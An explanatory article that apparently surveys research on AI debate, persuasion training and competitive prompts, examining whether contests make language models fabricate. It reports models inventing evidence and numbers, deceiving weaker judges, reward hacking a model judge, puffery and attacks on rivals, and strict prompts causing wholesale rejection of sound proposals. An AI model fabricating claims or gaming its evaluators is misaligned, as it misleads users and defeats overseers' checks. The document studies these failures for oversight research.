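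The guarantees can be weak in practice. An honest Alice can be sure of an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of rounds in which the players break a claim down. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because constructing him requires the true answers. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

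Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play this game, using questions about long passages and larger models in place of the human judge. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find the honest strategy even where it should win in theory, and they argue that small scale isn't the only cause of the failure.

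That conclusion seems stronger than the experiment can support. Both players started from a model with only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The researchers also trained it to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas the protocol rewards it for keeping the prover's winnings low. The experiment does show that proving a strategy is best doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

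### Four rules that change the payoff

Designers of a contest can change the terms of the inequality directly. Here are some changes to the opening example, again with made-up numbers:

| Rule | What changes | Fabrication pays while d is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original contest | – | 0.56 |
| Conceding earns 0.40 of a win | The honest option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.33 |
| A caught fabrication always loses | qc falls from 0.10 to 0 | 0.45 |
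| A caught fabrication loses and costs half a win | qc falls to −0.50 | 0.24 |

*Permission to concede* is the only one of the four rules that can work even if nobody detects fabrication. If conceding earned 0.55 or more, this debater would gain nothing by fabricating, even if d were zero. But a high reward would also tempt debaters with a decent case to give up. *AI safety via debate* suggests rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The opponent can then object if the answer could have been found.

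*An informed opponent* raises d because it can point out fabrications that the judge would miss. To do this, it needs access to the same source and has to keep up as the other side improves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states a similar condition, that better debaters should produce better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing.

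*A judge able to check* matters because an objection has no effect unless the judge accepts it. If the opponent spots 90 percent of fabrications and the judge accepts half of the resulting objections, d is only 0.45, and fabrication is advantageous in the original contest. If the judge accepts 80 percent of them, d is 0.72 and it isn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability level.

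*A penalty for being caught* either lowers qc or applies after the verdict. It is only as reliable as the checks used to impose it. If the judge imposes it on the opponent's word alone, the opponent can win by falsely accusing an honest debater of fabrication.

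## What competitive prompts alone do to accuracy

A few sentences in a prompt can turn a shared task into a contest, even if the model was never rewarded for winning during training. Researchers can run the same models on the task with and without those sentences and attribute the difference in results to the prompt. In one such experiment, researchers threatened the losing model with removal. In another, they had models review research plans and told them to reject by default.

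### A threat to remove the loser

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time work on the same task over several rounds. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In each round, they read everything the group had written so far, then submitted new proposals at the same time. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game, that a model could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser "will receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform". The control was an ordinary discussion among the same models, without the threat.

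Although this setup was also called debate, it differed from the debates described so far because nobody gave the models opposing answers to defend, and a model could agree with a rival or change its mind. The researchers also told the models that their first priority was to complete the task, and did not advise them to put winning above absolute honesty, as Khan and colleagues' consultant prompt did. So neither an order to defend a falsehood nor permission to lie can explain a fall in accuracy here.

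The models answered hard search questions that each had one correct answer, wrote research proposals on open questions, and wrote short essays arguing for a given position on a social issue. In some runs a separate model, the "fair judge", commented on every proposal after each round. The researchers also ran the competitive version with ten models.

| | 4 models, no threat | 4 models, threat | 4 models, threat and judge | 10 models, threat | 10 models, threat and judge |
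|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With four models, the threat cut factuality by almost two thirds on research proposals and by about half on essays. Factuality fell much less on search questions, and since the averages come without margins of error, that smaller drop could be due to chance. The ten-model results can't show the threat's effect because every ten-model discussion included it.

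The models in the control group also read and answered one another, so the comparison isolates the effect of the threat and the rules that came with it, not the effect of debate. It also can't show which rule mattered. The prospect of removal might have caused the whole fall, or the statement that only one proposal could win might have been enough. The prompt was extreme, and a milder one, such as "the best answer wins", might do much less.

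### What the factuality score measures

Ma and colleagues scored factuality in three steps. A program extracted the individual claims from an answer and searched Google for evidence on each one. A language model then rated each claim 0 for false, 0.5 for partially true or 1 for true, and the score is the average. The scale has no rating for claims that nobody can check. Suppose a model writes an essay in favour of later school hours (a made-up example) with these claims:

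- "A trial in Leeds cut absences by 31 percent." Nobody ran such a trial, so this is fabrication.
- "A trial in York cut absences by 31 percent." The trial exists but found 13 percent, so this is probably an error.
- "No other reform would change children's lives so deeply." This is a boast that no search could confirm or refute.
- "Agent C's essay ignores the cost of buses." This may well be true, but no web page discusses Agent C's essay.

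All four could get a 0, and the essay's score would be the same if all four were fabrications.

Boasts and attacks seem to account for some of the fall, judging by the other measurements. A model grader rated each text from 0 to 4 for "puffery", grand claims that readers often can't disprove. Under the threat, average puffery rose from 0.74 to 2.62 on research proposals and from 0.50 to 1.80 on essays. Ratings for aggressiveness towards rivals rose from 0.06 to 1.59 on proposals and from 0.14 to 1.17 on essays. The essays also drifted from their topics over the rounds in 80.7 percent of cases, against 14.7 percent without the threat, and less of an essay can be confirmed through Google when more of it is about rivals' essays.

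Drift can't explain all of the lost factuality, because the research proposals drifted less under the threat (17.5 percent of cases, against 25.4 percent without it) and still lost most of theirs. But the proposals scored only 0.28 for factuality even without the threat. Leading models are unlikely to get most ordinary factual claims wrong, so the task itself probably explains the low score. A research proposal consists largely of plans, and a search can't confirm that a planned study will recruit 500 patients.

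The score is also a rate per claim, so a lower score could mean that the competing models made more false claims in total or fewer true ones. Measuring how much of the fall was fabrication would require reading the claims that scored 0 and sorting them, as in the list above.

### Feedback that did not check facts

The fair judge roughly doubled factuality on research proposals, from 0.10 to 0.21, and raised it from 0.26 to 0.36 on essays. Its instructions for these two tasks asked for scores on comprehensiveness, detail, feasibility and novelty, followed by a line of advice on the proposal's drawbacks. They didn't mention truth, so the gains don't show that the judge caught false claims. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments refocused the models on the task, which fits the fall in drift on the essays from 80.7 to 9.1 percent.

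On search questions, accuracy halved, from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the instructions did ask the judge to rate it. Ma and colleagues think the comments made the models converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked the judge to score how much confidence an answer showed without giving it the correct answer. A judge that rewards confidence but can't tell which answer is right could easily steer a group towards a wrong one.

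In another version, the models reviewed one another and voted for the worst proposal, and the group actually eliminated members over the rounds. Puffery on essays was still lower in this version, at 1.03, than when the models faced only the threat of elimination, at 1.80. The paper gives no factuality scores for this version.

### A prompt to reject by default

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of hostile review that has no opponent or prize. The researchers selected papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on which reviewers largely agreed. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, which they labeled using the reviewers' scores, 641 as sound and 458 as flawed.

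Twelve models then classified each proposal as high or low in rigour and gave a justification. The standard prompt described the two categories and asked for a verdict. The strict prompt told the model to act as a demanding senior reviewer, to choose "low" unless the evidence for rigour was clear, and to prefer "low" if information was missing.

On average, the strict prompt cut wrong approvals from 74.0 to 19.9 percent of the flawed proposals and correct approvals from 91.8 to 36.2 percent of the sound ones. The average model approved about 248 fewer flawed proposals and about 356 fewer sound ones.

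Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can help explain this. For example, a reviewer might form an impression of each proposal's quality and approve those above some threshold. Sound proposals make a better impression on average than flawed ones, but the two groups overlap. Raising the threshold therefore makes the reviewer reject more of both. A reviewer who is better at telling the groups apart can reject more flawed proposals without rejecting more sound ones.

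The usual measure of separation is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the two groups' average impressions in standard deviations. If the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread,

d′ = z(share of sound proposals approved) − z(share of flawed proposals approved),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who can't tell the groups apart approves the same share of each and has a d′ of zero. For the standard prompt, the averages give 1.39 − 0.64 = 0.75. For the strict prompt they give −0.35 − (−0.85), or about 0.49. These values and the others in the table below are own arithmetic from the published percentages, since Ho and colleagues don't report d′.

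| | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 0.75 |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% | – |

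If the strict prompt had only moved the threshold, d′ would have stayed at 0.75, and a model that wrongly approved 19.9 percent of flawed proposals would have approved about 46 percent of sound ones, but the actual figure was 36 percent. Averages over different models can mislead, but the individual results look similar. Among the ten models for which d′ can be calculated under both prompts, it fell clearly in seven and hardly changed in three. The models may not have become worse at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, because moving the threshold alone changes d′ if their impressions of one group vary more than their impressions of the other. But there's no sign that telling models to be harsh made them better at recognising flaws.

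The effect of the strict prompt depends heavily on how readily a model already approves proposals, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 show. Under the standard prompt, Claude approved nearly every proposal, including most of the flawed ones. The strict prompt made its verdicts more balanced and raised its macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to the two categories, from 60.2 to 69.1. Its number of correct verdicts barely changed (from about 752 to 756 of 1,099), so it mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. GPT-5.4 was already fairly balanced under the standard prompt. Under the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal, and its macro F1 fell from 69.6 to 29.4.

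The conference's reviewers had seen the papers' results, but the models had not. To check whether this distorted the comparison, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. By those judgements, the strict prompt still cut wrong approvals from 64.8 to 15.0 percent and correct approvals from 91.1 to 32.5 percent. Under the strict prompt, the models also wrongly rejected 61.3 percent of the papers that the conference had singled out for talks or special mention, nearly the same as the 63.8 percent for all sound proposals.

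The reaction to the strict prompt doesn't depend on post-training. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, recognised 92.5 percent of sound proposals under the standard prompt and 3.4 percent under the strict one. The post-trained version's rate fell from 92.8 to 17.2 percent. One of Jones and Bergen's explanations for deceptive text is that a model produces what usually follows the instruction it was given. That fits these results, because a demand for severity is usually followed by a severe review.

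### From wrong rejections to invented faults

A model that wrongly rejects a proposal hasn't necessarily invented a fault. One of the flawed proposals claimed that a speech-processing method would need little computing power, but its list of measurements didn't include how much it used. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and approved the proposal anyway. With a higher threshold, it could have rejected the proposal for that same true reason. Even when GPT-5.4 rejected all 641 sound proposals, it may not have fabricated anything, because every summary leaves something out and the strict prompt made missing information a reason to reject. *SoundnessBench* scores the verdicts and doesn't count invented faults in the justifications.

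In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for language errors in passages that a human annotator had already corrected, and some prompts included a misleading number of errors. The annotator had marked four errors in one passage. GPT-4o reported only one, the word "theirselves", when the prompt gave no number, but it reported six when the prompt gave the number six. The five additions were trivial points or not errors, such as the spacing around punctuation and an article that was already standard. The higher number apparently didn't help it find the three marked errors it had missed.

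A reviewer who must report six faults in a text that contains four has to make up at least two. GPT-4o made up more than that because it had found only one, so the number of invented faults depends on the reviewer's skill as well as on the quota. (Another annotator might have accepted one or two of the additions, since people disagree about what counts as an error.)

The other published cases had different results. In another passage with four marked errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when the prompt gave no number and only two when the prompt gave the number two. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the number five, reported two, fewer than the passage contained. The published cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often a quota leads models to invent faults, but they show that a number in the prompt can do so even without a rival, and that some models don't fill the quota.

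### Confidence that rises during a debate

Letting a debater concede, one of the remedies in the previous section, works best if the debater can tell when it is losing. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* suggests that prompted models are bad at this. In 60 policy debates among ten models, each debater privately stated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50 percent, but it was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent after the closing ones. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75 percent chance.

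Timing may explain some of this overconfidence. Each model stated its chance of winning before it could read its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. But that difference should matter less as the number of speeches grows, yet confidence rose.

When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When one added sentence in the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence started at 50.0 percent and rose only to 57.1. The share of debates in which both sides claimed at least 75 percent confidence fell from 35.0 percent to zero.

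Suppose conceding earns 0.40 of a win, as in the earlier example, and a debater has a 30 percent chance of winning if it argues honestly. It should concede, but if it estimates its chance at 75 percent, it will keep arguing. Overconfidence could therefore undermine a rule that would otherwise reward honesty. Whether overconfidence leads to more fabrication is unknown, because the experiment didn't count false claims. The experiment also had no control group outside a contest, so the models may overrate their work even when they aren't competing.

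### Arguing against one's own answer

A model that argues for an answer it would otherwise reject probably has more reason to invent support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first recorded how four models answered moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. The researchers asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model answered consistently. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and let the model choose which side to argue. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution would face a judge who favored vigilante justice.

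In both debate and consultancy, the models tended to choose the judge's presumed side over their own earlier answer, so the presence of an opponent doesn't seem to cause the switch. This suggests that letting a model choose its side, as Irving and colleagues propose, won't keep it to its own answer if it has information about the judge's views.

The models won debates more often when they argued for their earlier answer. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku with instructions to be objective, shared the debaters' opinions, especially since some of the dilemmas have a fairly obvious answer. Another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater and rated the ones against the debater's earlier answer as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Neither finding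 is much evidence about fabrication, because an opinion on a dilemma can't be checked against a source.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions that have correct answers. They gave small open models a false answer and told them to defend it forcefully, without expressing doubt or mentioning contrary evidence. For instance, one model had to argue that sharks can't get cancer, and it cited their "unique immune system". A second copy of the model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and a third acted as judge. The judge sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence.

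This experiment shows that models will follow an order to defend a falsehood. Because the researchers supplied the false answers, it can't show that competition makes models invent them. The models could have fabricated only the supporting details, and the researchers measured the judge's mistakes without counting those fabrications. The two sides also had different instructions about style, so the judge may have sided with the falsehood in some contests just because its defender was the only one trying to persuade.

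*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) lists "fake evidence" among the tricks that dishonest debaters use. The term includes misreadings of the task's requirements, some of which could be honest errors by the definition used here. The paper proposes replacing the contest with a collaborative discussion in which models fill in one another's missing points. The new design also checks that quotations match the source exactly. If it produced less fake evidence, the quotation check might be the reason, and designers could add the same check to a contest.

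### Whether competition necessarily lowers accuracy

The results of the Hunger Game experiment suggest that competition does not lower factuality by a fixed amount. When Ma and colleagues added the fair judge, the models still faced removal and only one could win. Yet factuality recovered 0.11 of the 0.18 it had lost on research proposals (about 61 percent) and 0.10 of the 0.24 it had lost on essays (about 42 percent). Most of the loss on proposals and a good part of the loss on essays therefore depended on the feedback the models received.

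Neither recovery was complete, and the remaining loss may be unavoidable. The experiment can't rule this out, but it gives little support for it. The judge wasn't asked about truth on those two tasks, so the experiment never tested the most obvious remedy, which is feedback on whether the claims are true.

The models also reacted differently to the same threat. In the ten-model group, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Kimi K2 boasted and attacked their rivals less than the others did, though this doesn't show that they fabricated less.

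Ma and colleagues also asked the models whether they or the rules were to blame for their excessive competitiveness. The answers depended on whether the researchers had told the model it had won or lost. In the four-model group, o3 blamed the rules in 7.0 percent of cases when told it had won and 86.0 percent when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42.1 percent and 1.8 percent. Because the explanations changed this much with the outcome, they are poor evidence of what caused the competitiveness.

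Competitive pressure therefore doesn't necessarily make models fabricate. A severe threat on open-ended tasks can lower the share of claims that a web search supports, and it probably also leads to more false claims, but how much of this is fabrication is unknown.

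## Training and selecting models to win

A company can have a language model write several advertisements for each product, show them to an audience, and train the model on the ones the audience prefers. The model then writes more advertisements like those, and the company can repeat the process. If false claims help advertisements win, the model will learn to make them.

Suppose 2 percent of the model's advertisements contain an invented feature, and an advertisement with one beats an honest advertisement 60 percent of the time (both figures are made up). If the audience compares two advertisements at a time, the share of winners with an invented feature is

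x² + 2x(1 − x) × 0.6,

where x is the share before the vote. The first term covers pairs in which both advertisements contain an invented feature, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. For x = 0.02 the result is about 2.4 percent. If the model copies the mix of winners exactly, the share reaches about 11 percent after ten rounds.

A check before the vote can stop this. If a checker disqualifies a share d of the advertisements with invented features, their win rate against honest ones falls to 0.6 × (1 − d), which is below 50 percent when d exceeds one sixth. The debater in the earlier payoff example needed a much stronger check because its honest alternative was so weak.

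False claims can also become more common when they don't help an advertisement win. Suppose the audience likes detail, and one in ten of the details the model adds is wrong. Selecting the most detailed advertisements then also selects more false claims, although true details would have won just as often. In that case a company could remove the false claims without losing sales.

### Three simulated markets

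El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran one round of this loop in three simulated markets: product sales pitches, campaign statements, and social-media posts about news articles. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

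The prompts asked for persuasive messages but told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the source. Once the models had been trained, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items per market for problems. The table gives the share of messages with a problem and, in brackets, the change relative to the untrained model.

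| | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Sales misrepresentation, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Election disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social-media disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
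| Social-media disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Some of the relative increases look large because the starting rates were so low. The 57 percent rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation, for example, was from about 9 pitches to about 15 out of 1,024. It came with almost no competitive gain, since the trained model won only 50.08 percent of its contests against the untrained one. On social media, by contrast, Llama trained with text feedback won 52.4 percent of contests against its untrained version, while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. The paper's abstract obscures this difference between the models by pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation.

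"Disinformation" here means any number that doesn't appear in the source. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80, which might be rounding. The grader would also flag a correct number from another source, and it would miss an invented quotation. The sales test is broader and covers any pitch that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", but the description never mentioned silicone, so the claim is a fabrication unless the case is silicone.

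El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so the differences between their rates in the two runs give a rough idea of how much the rates vary by chance. Untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78 percent the first time and 5.86 percent the second. Llama's rate fell by about that much after training, so the fall may be partly due to chance, although it occurred with both audiences and both training methods. The smaller rises in the table could also be due to chance. Qwen's rise with text feedback on social media is less likely to be, since it was larger and happened again with the second audience (from 2.70 to 4.79 percent).

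With the second audience, the trained models gained on average at least as many wins as before, but election disinformation did not rise on average. At least in this simulation, the same loop could produce winning messages without more invented numbers. The experiment has no version trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear whether the changes come from the audience's choices or from the extra training.

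### Paying a model to change a juror's mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase in fabrication. The researchers used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who gave a probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. Training rewarded the prosecutor mainly for raising that probability. No defence lawyer took part. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so another model could count claims that had no basis in the list. The researchers counted distortions of real evidence separately.

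When the juror started at a 10 percent chance of convicting, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Training increased the amount by which the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's probability of convicting, from 49 percentage points to 86. After training, the models also fabricated more in two conversations they had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition.

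How hard the juror was to convince made a difference. With a juror who started at 50 percent, the smaller model ended up fabricating in 73 percent of cases, and with the juror who started at 10 percent it did so in nearly all of them. One plausible reason is that a sceptical juror leaves more to gain once the real evidence has run out. (The evidence list is short, and a prosecutor with three turns to fill may soon have used all of it.)

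Wei and colleagues then compared 8,800 conversations to see which tactics were associated with the highest final probability of conviction, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. False information was among the tactics with the strongest association, but so were some honest ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not distinguish between false and honest tactics. Because these results are correlations, they don't prove that the false claims raised the probability of conviction.

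The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise that their claims were false. They extracted claims, showed the model the evidence and asked whether the claims were true. One claim, from the trial of Francis Smith, who was charged with murder after a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Given the same claims, models accepted more as true after training than before, and they made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deception and some is a failure to notice that a claim has no support. A trained model might also have learned to defend any claim that helps the prosecution, in which case its answers would not reliably show what it can recognise.

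### Persuading real people

In both of those experiments, models played the audience. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade people in the UK. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. A model with web search then graded 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

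The grader rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, with a score above 50 out of 100. The rest could be errors, exaggerations or fabrications, and the grades don't distinguish between them.

A prompt telling the models to concentrate on presenting plenty of high-quality facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. It moved people 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 release of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The model also made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10. Participants who talked to it under this prompt therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

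Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of using earlier conversations to make models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. On two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. In the second, which was closer to the loop used in *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained the Llama models directly on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. The conversations came from several models, including GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating better models.

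The paper also reports a much larger fall in accuracy, of 12.53 percentage points, between the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published what it changed, and it may not have been training for persuasion. The comparison shows that a company's post-training can make a model both more persuasive and less accurate, but the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to competition.

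Two results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that false claims came along with the volume of detail and weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points and its persuasiveness fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The first test is weak, though, because the model added so few false claims that any effect would be hard to detect.

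### Why audiences reward volume

A later experiment adds evidence that models persuade through quantity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with people who had good reason to be persuasive, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models had a fact-heavy prompt for the political conversations but no special training, and they were more persuasive than every group. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds.

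The researchers then made the models write at about the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than debaters who had received coaching. (The limit also changed the delay and the length of the messages, so the claims may not account for all of the drop.)

In a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of *accurate* claims explained 75 percent. The difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts overlap heavily. The researchers also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

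An audience like this can't discourage fabrication. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well and nobody checks them, a training loop will favour whatever lets the model make more claims. A model could win that way honestly while it has plenty of true things to say, but once it runs out, it gains by inventing more.

### Training against an opponent

An older experiment seems to show the opposite effect. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael describe it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through self-play, in which it debated copies of itself on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. At a given point in a debate, the model produced two speeches for the same side. The researchers played the debate out from each one and trained the model to prefer the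 speech that left the judge more confident in its side. They trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, in a similar way.

After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than before. The consultants' speeches contained 70 percent fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on debates and no more accurate on consultancies. The consultants learned to win more often, but the tricks that worked on the judge they trained with transferred less well to another judge than the debaters' methods did.

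Quoting more doesn't necessarily mean fabricating less. In one published debate, two copies of the fully trained model argue over why a family is travelling through space. One claims that the story explicitly describes a missionary effort to colonise planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to having lots of babies. The other claims that the story explicitly gives money as the motive, and quotes a grandfather complaining about relatives who want his fortune. Counting quoted words would register both quotations as more evidence because they are real, but neither states what the debater claims.

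In the most relevant recent successor, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the solver trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so approval rose while accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic that attacked each solution, the judge could still tell right from wrong for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when trained on the correct answers themselves.

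The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The solver started out getting nearly two thirds of the problems right, so the critic was almost certainly persuading the judge to reject many correct answers. The rewards help explain this, because the critic received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. If it honestly confirmed a correct solution and the judge agreed, it earned nothing, even under a version of the prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic also beat the judge with spurious criticisms.

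### What could explain the opposite results

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Arnesen and his co-authors counted quoted words, El and Zou counted numbers missing from the source, and the persuasion experiments checked claims against the web. A model can both quote more and invent more, as GPT-4o apparently did when the fact-heavy prompt raised its counts of accurate and inaccurate claims. So the debate result doesn't show that the trained debaters fabricated less.

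Instructions can't explain the difference, because they should have produced the opposite one. El and Zou told their models to be faithful to the source. The debaters' prompts were based on those of Khan and colleagues, which put winning first. Such prompts are still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes one in which "winning the game is the primary objective" and debaters are forbidden to concede.

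The presence of an opponent is a more plausible explanation, and Arnesen and colleagues tested it fairly directly, since their debaters and consultants worked on the same stories for the same judge. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 75 percent of the time when it read two separate consultancies side by side, one for each answer, compared with 77 percent for debates. It was also as accurate after debates with one round of speeches, which left no room for rebuttal, as after debates with two. The researchers suggest that debaters learn to avoid baseless claims because they look weaker beside well-supported ones.

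Comparing messages can't be enough to prevent false claims, though. The simulated shoppers and voters in *Moloch's Bargain* also saw two messages side by side, and some kinds of false claim still increased. Both messages promoted the same product or candidate, and neither could point out the other's errors. None of these experiments trained rival sellers that could read the product description and attack each other's pitches. Doing so would test whether an informed opponent can limit false claims in a market, as it may have done in debate.

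A written source doesn't prevent fabrication by itself either. The Old Bailey prosecutors had a list of evidence and invented claims anyway. In the story debates, the judge depended on quotations that a program could match against the text, which may have made quoting worthwhile for the debaters. The consultants also had the stories, but they quoted less as training went on. There is still no experiment that trains debaters with and without a quotation check and then counts their fabrications.

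Results also depend on the judge. Before Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge, it agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues found that solvers learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, and that letting the solver reply to the critic could make up for the judge's weakness. They also found that without a word limit, the critic dominated the exchange.

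Wei and colleagues changed the reward itself, deducting points when the prosecutor used a dishonest tactic. Combining this penalty with guidance on acceptable tactics and a few honest examples to imitate gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not, on its own, reliably make them more honest. This fits how the reward worked, because a prosecutor that could spot a false claim still earned more by making it if the juror believed it.

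## Citing retrieved passages and checking quotations

A debater that cites a passage for each claim gives the judge something to check besides how convincing the speech sounds. This practice, called retrieval-grounded citation, usually has four steps: a search program fetches passages from a source, a model writes claims and cites a passage for each one, a person or program checks each citation, and the judge sees the claim with the result of that check.

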